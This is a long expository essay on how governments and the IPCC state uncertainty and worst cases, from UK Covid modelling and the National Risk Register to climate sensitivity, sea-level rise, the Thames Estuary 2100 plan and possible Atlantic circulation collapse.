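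Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, had warned in September that there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November. That earlier warning also drew accusations of alarmism, but it turned out to be about right. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered in England* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke pointed out that deaths had almost reached that level by the end of October. He thought the outdated projections had "muddied the waters". The case for a lockdown did not depend on 4,000 deaths a day, and using the figure made the case easier for opponents to attack.

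The UK government's *Coronavirus press conferences quality and methodology information report* later set out a procedure for these briefings. Staff would usually publish the slides and data during the press conference, with notes on the data's limitations.

### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 a new variant, Omicron, was spreading quickly, and scientists did not yet know how severe it was. SPI-M's modellers published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day if the government added no new rules.

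Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked on Twitter why the modellers had not included a scenario in which Omicron was milder, as early evidence from South Africa suggested. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, replied that they generally modelled what they were asked to. He saw little use in a scenario that left ministers nothing to decide. Nelson objected that ministers were considering new restrictions without seeing a plausible scenario in which those restrictions were unnecessary.

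Medley's approach makes sense if the purpose is to test whether hospitals could cope. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to impose restrictions, because the probability of the mild case affects whether restrictions would do more good than harm. If there was a 70% chance that existing rules would be enough, ministers needed to know that as much as the worst case.

The government added no further restrictions in England, and deaths stayed below the bottom of the range. This was a fairer test than the one in March 2020, because the scenarios' main condition was met. People still became more cautious over Christmas, and many had booster jabs, but Omicron was also milder than the scenarios had assumed.

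### The Covid-19 Inquiry's findings

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic. In her first report, published in July 2024, she concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one of influenza. She criticized its reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and recommended that planners consider a wider range. She also found that they had concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and paid too little attention to preventing its spread. The worst-case scenario may have contributed to that imbalance, since it left out anything the government might do.

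Hallett's second report, on political decisions, came out in November 2025. She found that ministers had not clearly told SAGE what they were trying to achieve, which limited the value of its advice. Modellers making conditional projections cannot tell which policies to compare if they don't know whether ministers want to minimize deaths, keep hospitals open or avoid a lockdown.

Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late". She cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Like the estimate of 470,000 lives saved, this figure depends on a projection of what would have happened under a different policy. It is probably more reliable, because moving a lockdown by one week is a much smaller change to what happened than removing every restriction.

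### Likelihoods in the National Risk Register

The government now publishes a likelihood alongside its reasonable worst cases. The National Risk Register, its public list of the main dangers facing the country, uses a five-point scale of probability ranges: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, these probabilities cover a five-year period. The 2023 edition put a pandemic in the 5–25% band, with a worst case of up to 840,000 deaths. The 2025 edition kept the same scale.

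This is much more informative than a death toll alone, but it is unclear how well the probability fits the scenario. The earlier estimate of 3–4% a year for any flu pandemic works out at 14–18% over five years, in the middle of the 5–25% band. None of the four flu pandemics since 1918 killed anything like 840,000 people in Britain, so one that severe should be considerably less likely than a pandemic of any size. Other viruses could make up some of the difference, but the 5–25% may still be too high for a pandemic that kills 840,000 people, even if it is about right for pandemics in general.

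## The climate panel's likelihood words and missing best estimates

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has published numerical meanings for its likelihood words since 2001. Unlike Britain's risk register, which now gives a probability with each worst case, the IPCC does not put probabilities on future emissions. In 2013 it also dropped its best estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause.

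### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale that IPCC authors still use.

| Likelihood word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
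| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's likelihood bands overlap, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, with no upper limit. In the 2001 report it meant 66–90%. When the panel gives a "likely" range for warming or sea-level rise, there may be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

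Confidence has a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high". Authors judge it from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and from how much experts and studies agree. It is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But if the only evidence for a 95% chance that a fishery will collapse is one weak study, confidence in that estimate should be low.

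Under the 2010 guidance, authors should normally have high confidence in a probability before they express it as a likelihood word, and they can then omit the confidence level. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, they should give a confidence level and no probability. If they have a full probability distribution, they should show it. Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred precise figures, such as 90–95%, to the words in the table, and told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they didn't know.

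### From evidence to a word

In 2013 the IPCC concluded that it was "extremely likely" that people had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. The measured warming was about 0.65°C, so the panel had to judge whether people had caused more than 0.33°C of it.

Researchers estimated that contribution by comparing the observed pattern of warming with patterns from climate models. For example, greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. The mixture of causes that best matched the observations put the human contribution at about 0.7°C, with a likely range of 0.6–0.8°C. The human contribution could exceed the total warming because natural influences might have cooled the planet slightly.

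Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve, with two-thirds of the probability within 0.1°C of the central estimate. The standard deviation is then about 0.1°C, and half of the warming, 0.33°C, is more than three and a half standard deviations below the central estimate. The chance that people caused less than half of the warming would be under one in 1,000, which would justify "virtually certain".

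The panel chose a weaker phrase, which left room for errors the calculation did not cover. For example, the models might have simulated too little natural climate variation over decades. Mastrandrea and colleagues had warned that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, but there is no formula for how much to allow for it.

### Who chooses the word

Each chapter's authors choose its likelihood words and confidence levels, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a workshop. Governments and observer organizations nominate the authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders select them. The 2010 guidance suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The American swine flu committee of 1976 did not do this, and its members never learned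 how much their estimates differed.

The IPCC's 195 member governments can accept or reject a full report but do not negotiate its text. Scientists draft and revise the summary for policymakers, and the governments then meet to negotiate it line by line, almost always reaching consensus. Afterwards, authors may make small changes to the chapters to match the approved summary, a process known as "trickle-back".

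Governments can influence the wording that most readers see. *Delays and Disagreements*, by the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that some delegations tried to weaken or remove accepted scientific language at the meeting that approved the outlines for the seventh assessment. The episode shows that these delegations care about wording, but because they were negotiating outlines, it doesn't show that they have changed a probability.

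### How the guidance changed

Richard Moss and the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote guidance on uncertainty for the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001. In *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty*, Moss (2011) writes that they had tried to work out how to combine individual judgements into a group position and how to stop people from treating slight disagreement as pure speculation. Statistics alone could not answer the IPCC's questions because, as the assessment's *Working Group II* volume points out, nobody can run a controlled experiment on the planet in advance.

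Moss and Schneider gave each confidence level a probability range, with "high confidence" meaning 67–95%. But the physical scientists in Working Group I mostly used likelihood words, which had their own probability ranges. The IPCC (2005) guidance for the fourth assessment kept both systems but redefined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It complained that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to test. Mastrandrea and colleagues then removed the probabilities from the confidence scale, so "high confidence" means roughly 80% in the 2007 report but has no numerical meaning in the 2013 report.

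The IPCC's briefing paper for its February 2026 workshop still cites the 2010 note as the guidance in use, although work on the seventh assessment has begun. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three special reports published after the fifth assessment, describes complaints that authors apply the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales are unclear. Miersch and colleagues (2026) found in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence levels often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. For evidence on climate policies, they propose basing the levels on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for studies and grade them by rules set in advance.

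### The 2001 dispute over scenario probabilities

The 2001 report projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. This range combined uncertainty about the climate's response with the differences between 35 scenarios of future emissions. The team that wrote the scenarios, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, had deliberately given them no probabilities.

Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001, arguing that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or a serious one. He warned that if the experts would not give probabilities, less knowledgeable readers would make up their own, and many would assume that every scenario was equally likely.

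Assuming that the scenarios are equally likely makes the answer depend on which ones the designers included. Suppose two of six scenarios lead to more than 4°C of warming. A reader who counts all six equally gets a probability of 33%. If the designers then add two low scenarios to study ambitious policies, the probability falls to 25%, though the outlook for emissions has not changed.

Two months later in *Science*, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the 35 scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had expected readers to do, and calculated a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C for warming without climate policy.

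Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied to Schneider in *Nature* that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, whereas the coming century will happen only once and depends on human choices. They feared that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge and hide how open the future was.

People routinely give probabilities for one-time events such as elections, and Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a reactor accident that had never happened, so the fact that an event will happen only once is a weak reason to refuse a probability. Human choice is a stronger reason. Governments read IPCC reports partly to decide how much to emit, so an expert who tells them how likely high emissions are is predicting the governments' own decision. A conditional projection for each choice is more useful to them. But the mayor of a port city has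 almost no influence over global emissions, and needs to know how likely they are to be high before deciding how tall a sea wall to build.

Lempert (2004) calls the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts estimate the probability of each future and then rank policies by their expected results, which is difficult if experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Lempert and his colleagues favoured starting with the policies and looking for the conditions in which each would fail. For example, an engineer might find that a city's flood wall is high enough unless warming exceeds 4°C. The mayor still has to judge whether that much warming is likely enough to justify paying for a higher wall, but doesn't need a probability for every scenario.

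### The highest scenario

The scenarios that replaced the 2001 set included RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a blog post by climate scientists, the designers wanted a small set that covered 99% of the scenarios already published. They chose RCP8.5 as the top of that set, not as the most likely future.

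Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual". Some meant a world without climate policy, while others understood the phrase as the path the world was already on. In 2021 Chris Field, who helped write the 2010 guidance, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the description as "100% accurate". They meant a world with no climate policies, but by then many countries had them.

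Christopher Schwalm and colleagues offered a different defence in 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the scenario, and they considered it the best match for current policies until mid-century. That supports using it for the next few decades, but only weakly supports using it for the end of the century, because its distinctive feature is a huge expansion of coal that had not happened yet. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low but gave no figure.

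*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out the framework for the next set of emissions scenarios. Every few years, modelling groups run coordinated simulations of future climate, using scenarios that give them common assumptions (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The new set has seven scenarios, ranging from very low to high. The medium one assumes current policies continue, and the high one is for studying severe risks.

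Van Vuuren and colleagues also wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the scenario, treated this as an admission of failure. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) argued that tens of thousands of papers, along with many headlines and regulations, had relied on "impossible futures". He also disputed that cheaper renewables and new policies were the reason the scenario was implausible.

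RealClimate replied that replacing scenarios is routine and that scientists call the results "projections" because human behaviour is hard to predict. It accused Pielke and others of bad faith for presenting a planned update as an admission.

Both sides have a point. A study of how wheat responds to 4°C of warming is still useful if that much warming becomes less likely, but a study that used the highest scenario to estimate the expected cost of climate change probably overstated it. But Pielke restated "implausible" as "impossible". Neither word is on the IPCC's likelihood scale, and most people would give an implausible event some probability.

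In a May 2026 social media post, President Donald Trump wrote "good riddance" to the scenario. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, rated his claims about the scenario and the IPCC false.

The designers published final versions of the new scenarios that summer. According to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026), fossil fuels would release 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, 3,438 billion under the new high scenario and 2,528 billion under the new medium one.

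Warming could still be high even if emissions are lower. In most of the new simulations, modellers will specify emissions and let the model calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas many earlier simulations fixed the concentration. If forests and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide than expected, the same emissions could cause more warming.

The designers still do not say which scenario is most likely, and they warn readers not to assume it is the medium one. But they made a judgement about probability by calling the old high scenario implausible, which Grübler and Nakicenovic had wanted scenario writers to avoid. Someone who wants a forecast will probably use the medium scenario anyway, since it assumes current policies continue.

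### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. It depends on physical processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, so the argument from human choice does not apply to it. Even so, the IPCC changed how it reported the figure twice in fourteen years.

| IPCC report | Best estimate | Likely range | Other limits |
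|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 3°C | 2–4.5°C | Below 1.5°C very unlikely |
| 2013 | None | 1.5–4.5°C | Below 1°C extremely unlikely, above 6°C very unlikely |
| 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C very likely |

The 2013 report gave no best estimate because, according to a footnote, different lines of evidence disagreed. Climate models gave an average of about 3.2°C, while estimates based on the warming since the nineteenth century were often lower.

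Alexander Otto and colleagues published one of these lower estimates in 2013. They used a simple energy balance:

S = F × ΔT / (ΔQ − N)

Here S is the sensitivity and F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, which they put at 3.44 watts per square metre (W/m²). By the 2000s the planet had warmed by ΔT = 0.75°C, and the extra heating since the nineteenth century was ΔQ = 1.95 W/m². Of this, N = 0.65 W/m² was still going into the oceans and other slow parts of the climate. The warming had offset the remaining 1.30 W/m², which gives a sensitivity of 3.44 × 0.75 / 1.30, or about 2.0°C.

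In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of the likely range to 1.5°C, citing the longer temperature record and new estimates of the extra heating. A compromise best estimate of about 2.5°C would have hidden the disagreement, and few of the studies supported that figure. But the range alone did not show readers whether the evidence favoured 2°C, 3°C or neither.

By 2021 researchers had found a likely reason for the disagreement. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed slowly, and low clouds over them had continued to reflect sunlight. If those waters warm more, the clouds should thin and the planet will absorb more heat, so estimates based on past warming were probably too low. The panel combined that record with studies of clouds and ancient climates. It relied less on the models' sensitivities, some of which were above 5°C, and again gave a best estimate of 3°C, with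 a narrower range.

### How economists filled the gap

Economists need numbers for climate sensitivity to calculate the cost of climate change. In 2010, American officials estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, converted the IPCC's 2007 statement into a probability distribution. It had a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C, and no chance of one above 10°C. Its long upper tail raised the mean to 3.5°C.

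The officials kept this distribution after the IPCC withdrew its best estimate. In 2016 the National Academies advised them not to update the social cost of carbon merely to match the 2013 range. William Nordhaus used 2.9°C in the 2013 version of his economic model, DICE, and 3.1°C in the 2016 version. So the IPCC's old figure, or one close to it, remained in use while the IPCC gave no best estimate.

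Kevin Dayaratna, Ross McKitrick and David Kreutzer used a much lower estimate by Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry, with a median of about 1.6°C. In a 2017 paper they reported that using it lowered the social cost of carbon in DICE by 40–50%. Both 1.6°C and 3°C were inside the IPCC's likely range, so neither side had to contradict the IPCC to defend its choice.

The width of the range also affects the cost, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. Suppose damage is proportional to the square of the warming. A warming of 3°C then causes 9 units of damage. If an economist instead gives a quarter of the weight to 1.5°C, half to 3°C and a quarter to 4.5°C, the average warming is still 3°C, but the expected damage is

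0.25 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 3² + 0.25 × 4.5² = 10.125

This is 12.5% more than the damage at 3°C alone, because the extra damage at 4.5°C is greater than the reduction at 1.5°C. If damage rose with the cube of warming, the increase would be 37.5%.

Lowering the bottom of the range increases uncertainty, even though it sounds like good news. Mark Freeman, Gernot Wagner and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Climate sensitivity uncertainty: when is good news bad?* (2015) that dropping the best estimate could be bad news because it also increases uncertainty. If the economist has no best estimate and gives equal weight to 1.5, 3 and 4.5°C, expected damage rises to 10.5 units, about 17% more than for 3°C alone.

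The choice of central value has a larger effect. At 2°C, the value Otto and colleagues calculated, the damage would be 4 units, less than half the damage at 3°C. The IPCC's 2013 report gave economists an uncertainty range but no central value, so they had to choose one themselves.

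## Ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation: risks left outside the stated range

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres from the 1980–1999 average by the 2090s. This range made no allowance for the ice sheets flowing faster into the sea, the process that could do coastal cities the most harm. The heading above the figures described them as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

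### How readers took the 59 centimetres

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers carry ice into the sea. Glaciers can speed up if the floating shelves that hold them back break apart, or if meltwater reaches the bedrock and lubricates it. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently accelerated, but the IPCC wrote that models of the key processes did not yet exist. It therefore assumed that the extra flow seen between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate.

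That assumption added very little. In a post for RealClimate (2007), the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf broke down the central estimate for the highest emissions scenario. The expansion of warming seawater added 28 cm, and mountain glaciers added 12 cm. Extra snowfall on the ice sheets outweighed surface melting and removed 3 cm, while the faster ice flow added 3 cm. The ice sheets therefore contributed nothing on net, and the total was 40 cm.

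The text below the table explained that the rise could exceed 59 cm. If ice flow increased in step with temperature, it would add another 10 to 20 cm. The authors could not exclude larger values, and said they understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

Many journalists reported only the table. Some wrote that the IPCC had cut its highest projection from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm, and others that it had cut it to 43 cm, which was the middle of a range in an earlier draft. Rahmstorf showed that most of the apparent fall came from changes in method. Removing the 18 cm that the 2001 figure included for uncertainty about land ice leaves 70 cm. Stopping the projection in 2095 instead of 2100 lowers it to 65 cm, and using a 90% interval instead of 95% lowers it to 62 cm. The like-for-like fall was therefore about 3 cm of the apparent 29 cm.

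Rahmstorf thought a rise of more than a metre was possible. Faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more to the 59 cm. The sea-level table also omitted the extra warming that would result if land and oceans absorbed less carbon dioxide, which he estimated would raise the sea by roughly another 15 cm. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003 when the measured rise was 1.8 mm a year.

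### Why the authors left ice flow out

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out how the IPCC authors reached this decision. The 2001 report had treated the West Antarctic ice sheet as stable for the coming century and given an upper bound for its longer-term loss. New observations then undermined confidence in the models, and the 2007 authors gave no figure for either period.

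O'Reilly and colleagues considered the observations the main cause, but found that the IPCC had made agreement harder by bringing in new writing teams and changing the chapter structure. A different working group did give a figure in its volume of the same assessment. It had medium confidence that 1–4°C of further warming would melt enough ice to raise sea level by 4–6 metres or more over centuries to millennia.

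*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) sets out the alternatives the IPCC authors had in 2007. They could have used the old models with a warning, published several rough estimates side by side, or described their range as a probable lower bound. The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, proposed removing the ice-flow term from the table so that it would contain only what the models could calculate. No other delegation supported the idea, and one objection was that the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

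Several authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. They had good reason not to rely on the rough estimates, most of which had not yet been peer reviewed. But they could have called the range a probable lower bound without any new science, and that would have been harder for a journalist to report as good news. The climatologist Judith Curry, who often criticizes the IPCC, argued in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) that it should publish the full range of plausible outcomes, including back-of-the-envelope estimates. O’Reilly and her colleagues had suggested something similar.

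### From "several tenths of a meter" to 2 metres

The IPCC's next two major reports included some faster ice flow in the main range, but still described the most extreme ice loss separately.

| Report | Main range, highest emissions scenario | Statement about more extreme ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | Could add 0.1–0.2 m, and larger values possible |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | Collapse of parts of Antarctica would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" (medium confidence) |
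| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | A total approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) |

The three reports measured the rise from slightly different starting dates, which matters little here. The limit in the 2013 wording was too vague for planners to use. If "several tenths" means 0.3 m, the sea could rise by about 1.3 m, and if it means 0.7 m, by about 1.7 m. The 2021 wording included a height but no probability, and many readers could mistake "low confidence" for a low probability.

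Part of the case for 2 metres came from a process called marine ice-cliff instability. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can expose a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight, leaving an even taller cliff behind it. Rob DeConto and David Pollard included this process in an influential Antarctic model in 2016. In 2024 another team concluded that the physics behind the extreme projection was probably wrong, though they still projected that the ice would retreat rapidly. Mathieu Morlighem, a member of that team, says in Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024) that planners often look at the high-end figures when they consider building sea walls or moving people.

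DeConto told Drollette (2024), in *Figuring out the most realistic projections for sea-level rise*, that "low-likelihood" may be the wrong description for such outcomes because the uncertainty about them is so deep. The 2-metre figure assumed very high emissions, which scenario designers have since called implausible, so 2 metres by 2100 is less likely even if DeConto is right about the ice.

### Getting a probability from experts

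When models disagree, researchers can ask experts for probabilities and test how good each expert is at giving them. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, did this with 22 ice-sheet specialists at two workshops in 2018. The experts considered snowfall, surface melting and ice flow in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They assumed warming of either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, so they did not have to predict emissions or climate sensitivity.

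For each quantity, each expert gave a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately. They also answered 16 test questions from their own field whose answers the organizers already knew.

An expert who judges uncertainty well should have about 14 of the 16 true answers inside those ranges. The method scores this as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*). The score is about 0.99 with 14 answers inside the ranges and hits and misses split evenly between high and low, but about 0.001 with only eight inside. The method also rewards narrow ranges, but accuracy counts for far more.

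Bamber and colleagues ignored the sea-level estimates of anyone who scored below 0.01, which left eight experts. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have left only two. They chose the looser cut-off to include experts from both workshops, which widened the range somewhat.

They also asked whether extreme outcomes would occur together. Warming that makes Greenland's glaciers flow much faster may also melt its surface faster, so treating the two as independent understates the chance of a very large rise in sea level. In the hotter world, the rise by 2300 with a 5% chance of being exceeded was about 8.2 metres if the three ice sheets behaved independently and 9.7 metres if they were linked as the experts expected.

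Bamber and colleagues then added the other causes of sea-level rise to get totals for 2100.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise | 17% chance of exceeding | 5% chance of exceeding | 1% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.69 m | 0.98 m | 1.26 m | 1.63 m |
| 5°C | 1.11 m | 1.74 m | 2.38 m | 3.29 m |

On these figures, the chance of more than 2 metres of sea-level rise is between 5% and 17% if the world warms by 5°C, and below 1% if it warms by 2°C. A city can compare those probabilities with its decision threshold, but it could not do that with the phrase "cannot be ruled out". In 2021 the IPCC used the study as one source for its low-confidence projections.

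The test questions had known answers, so they could not show who was good at judging a collapse that nobody has observed. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes this objection and adds that experts tend to be overconfident. The experts' estimates also depend on what they have recently read. Bamber and colleagues thought their high figures probably reflected new research, including the work on ice cliffs, and found that the experts had become less certain since a similar exercise in 2012. If Morlighem's criticism of the ice-cliff theory holds up, a new panel might well give lower figures for the worst outcomes.

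### The Thames Estuary plan

London's planners prepared for an extreme rise in sea level without first agreeing how likely it was. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, protects central London from storm tides. Its engineers designed it to last 60 years, using assumptions about climate change from the early 1970s. According to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, so the planners could not wait for scientists to agree. They began work on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2003 and published it in 2012.

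The planners based their main programme on a rise of about 0.9 metres by 2100 and tested it against an extreme case of 2.7 metres. They worked out which defences could cope with each level. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the end of the century: improving the barrier, improving it and adding places to store floodwater, building a new barrier, or building one with locks. A barrier with locks could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms and still let ships through while closed.

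According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), staff monitor ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. More than 50 closures a year on average would leave too little time for maintenance. Staff reassess the plan every five years and fully update it every ten, changing only the dates and not the required wall heights.

For example, suppose a wall must be higher by the time the sea has risen 40 cm, and the work takes 20 years. At 5 mm a year, the sea will reach that level in 80 years, so the city can wait 60 years before it commits the money. At 10 mm a year, it can wait only 20 years. Planners who disagree about the rate can still agree that work should start 20 years before the sea reaches that level.

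The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says that the first full update requires the walls upstream of the barrier to be ready by 2050, 15 years sooner than planned. The update also moves the deadline for choosing between the long-term options from 2050 to 2040. The original plan called for an upgraded or new barrier by 2070. A decision in 2050 would have left 20 years for the work, the shortest time that GIZ gives, while a decision in 2040 leaves 30.

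The plan relies on agreed triggers, as critics of the 1976 swine flu programme had wanted, so it depends on detecting sea-level rise early enough to act. If ice loss suddenly sped up and the sea reached a critical level within 15 years, a city that needed 25 years to build a barrier would not finish it in time. The agency has kept all the options open until 2040 and is planning for the highest of the official British sea-level projections, which reduces that danger but cannot remove it.

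### A possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north to the seas around Greenland and Iceland, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the surface water and make it less likely to sink, which weakens the circulation. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, so even less water sinks. Beyond some point this process could continue until the circulation collapsed, which would cool northern Europe and shift the tropical rains that many farmers depend on.

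In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely" (at most 10%). In 2021 it had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Readers could tell that the IPCC was less sure than before, but not whether it now put the probability at 5% or 25%.

Experts interviewed individually had given very different probabilities. In a 2007 study by Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, eight of twelve specialists thought 4°C of warming by 2100 would bring a real chance of triggering a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and three of the eight put that chance above 40%.

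In July 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in *Nature Communications* that the Atlantic circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. Instruments have measured the whole circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer-lasting. They found this pattern in the temperatures and calculated when the circulation would reach the tipping point if the trend continued.

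Read as a forecast, the Ditlevsens' interval implies about a 97% chance of a collapse by 2095. Ten years before they published it, the IPCC had put the chance at no more than 10%. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within their model, which assumes that the circulation has a tipping point, that it is moving steadily towards that point, and that the temperatures of one patch of ocean indicate its strength. Like the old 80% figure for the Nankai Trough, the interval leaves out the possibility that the method is wrong.

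In *Science Advances* in 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested how much the estimated date of an Atlantic circulation collapse depends on the temperature record used and the method of filling gaps in it. Their estimates ranged from 2050 to 8065. This shows that a collapse cannot be dated from the historical data, but not that one is unlikely.

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists, including Rahmstorf, wrote an open letter to the Nordic Council of Ministers. They argued that the IPCC had underestimated the risk, and called passing a tipping point in the next few decades a "serious possibility", a phrase that American intelligence analysts in 1951 had interpreted in very different ways. The letter's main argument, that so large a catastrophe justifies precautions even at a modest probability, does not depend on an exact figure. But ministers choosing between a research programme and a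 costly redesign of their food and energy supplies would need at least a rough one.

Two studies in 2025 seemed to conflict. In February Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the Atlantic circulation weakened but never fully collapsed in 34 climate models, even with extreme warming or a large influx of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In August Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reported on simulations that continued beyond 2100. According to *The Guardian*, the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with medium emissions and 25% with low emissions.

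The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Drijfhout's team counted a very weak, shallow circulation as a shutdown, while Baker's team counted a weak remaining flow as survival. Most of the shutdowns also came after 2100, so they do not contradict the IPCC's statement about this century. A shutdown in 70% of runs does not imply a 70% probability, because the models share many assumptions and nobody chose them as a fair sample of possible futures.

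Governments have begun to respond without an agreed probability. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £81 million into a programme to detect tipping points early, including one in the North Atlantic. That November, Reuters reported that Iceland had classified a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a national security threat. A trigger like London's would be harder to set for the Atlantic, because researchers do not agree on which measurement would show that a collapse had begun.

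### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Brysse and colleagues argued that the omission of ice flow in 2007 was part of a wider pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

The main evidence came from earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. The 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. The projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which could only add to the warming.

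Interviews by Brysse and colleagues suggested that scientists lean towards caution partly because false alarms draw public attacks. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said that NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for being too cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes had been worse than the ones the IPCC printed.

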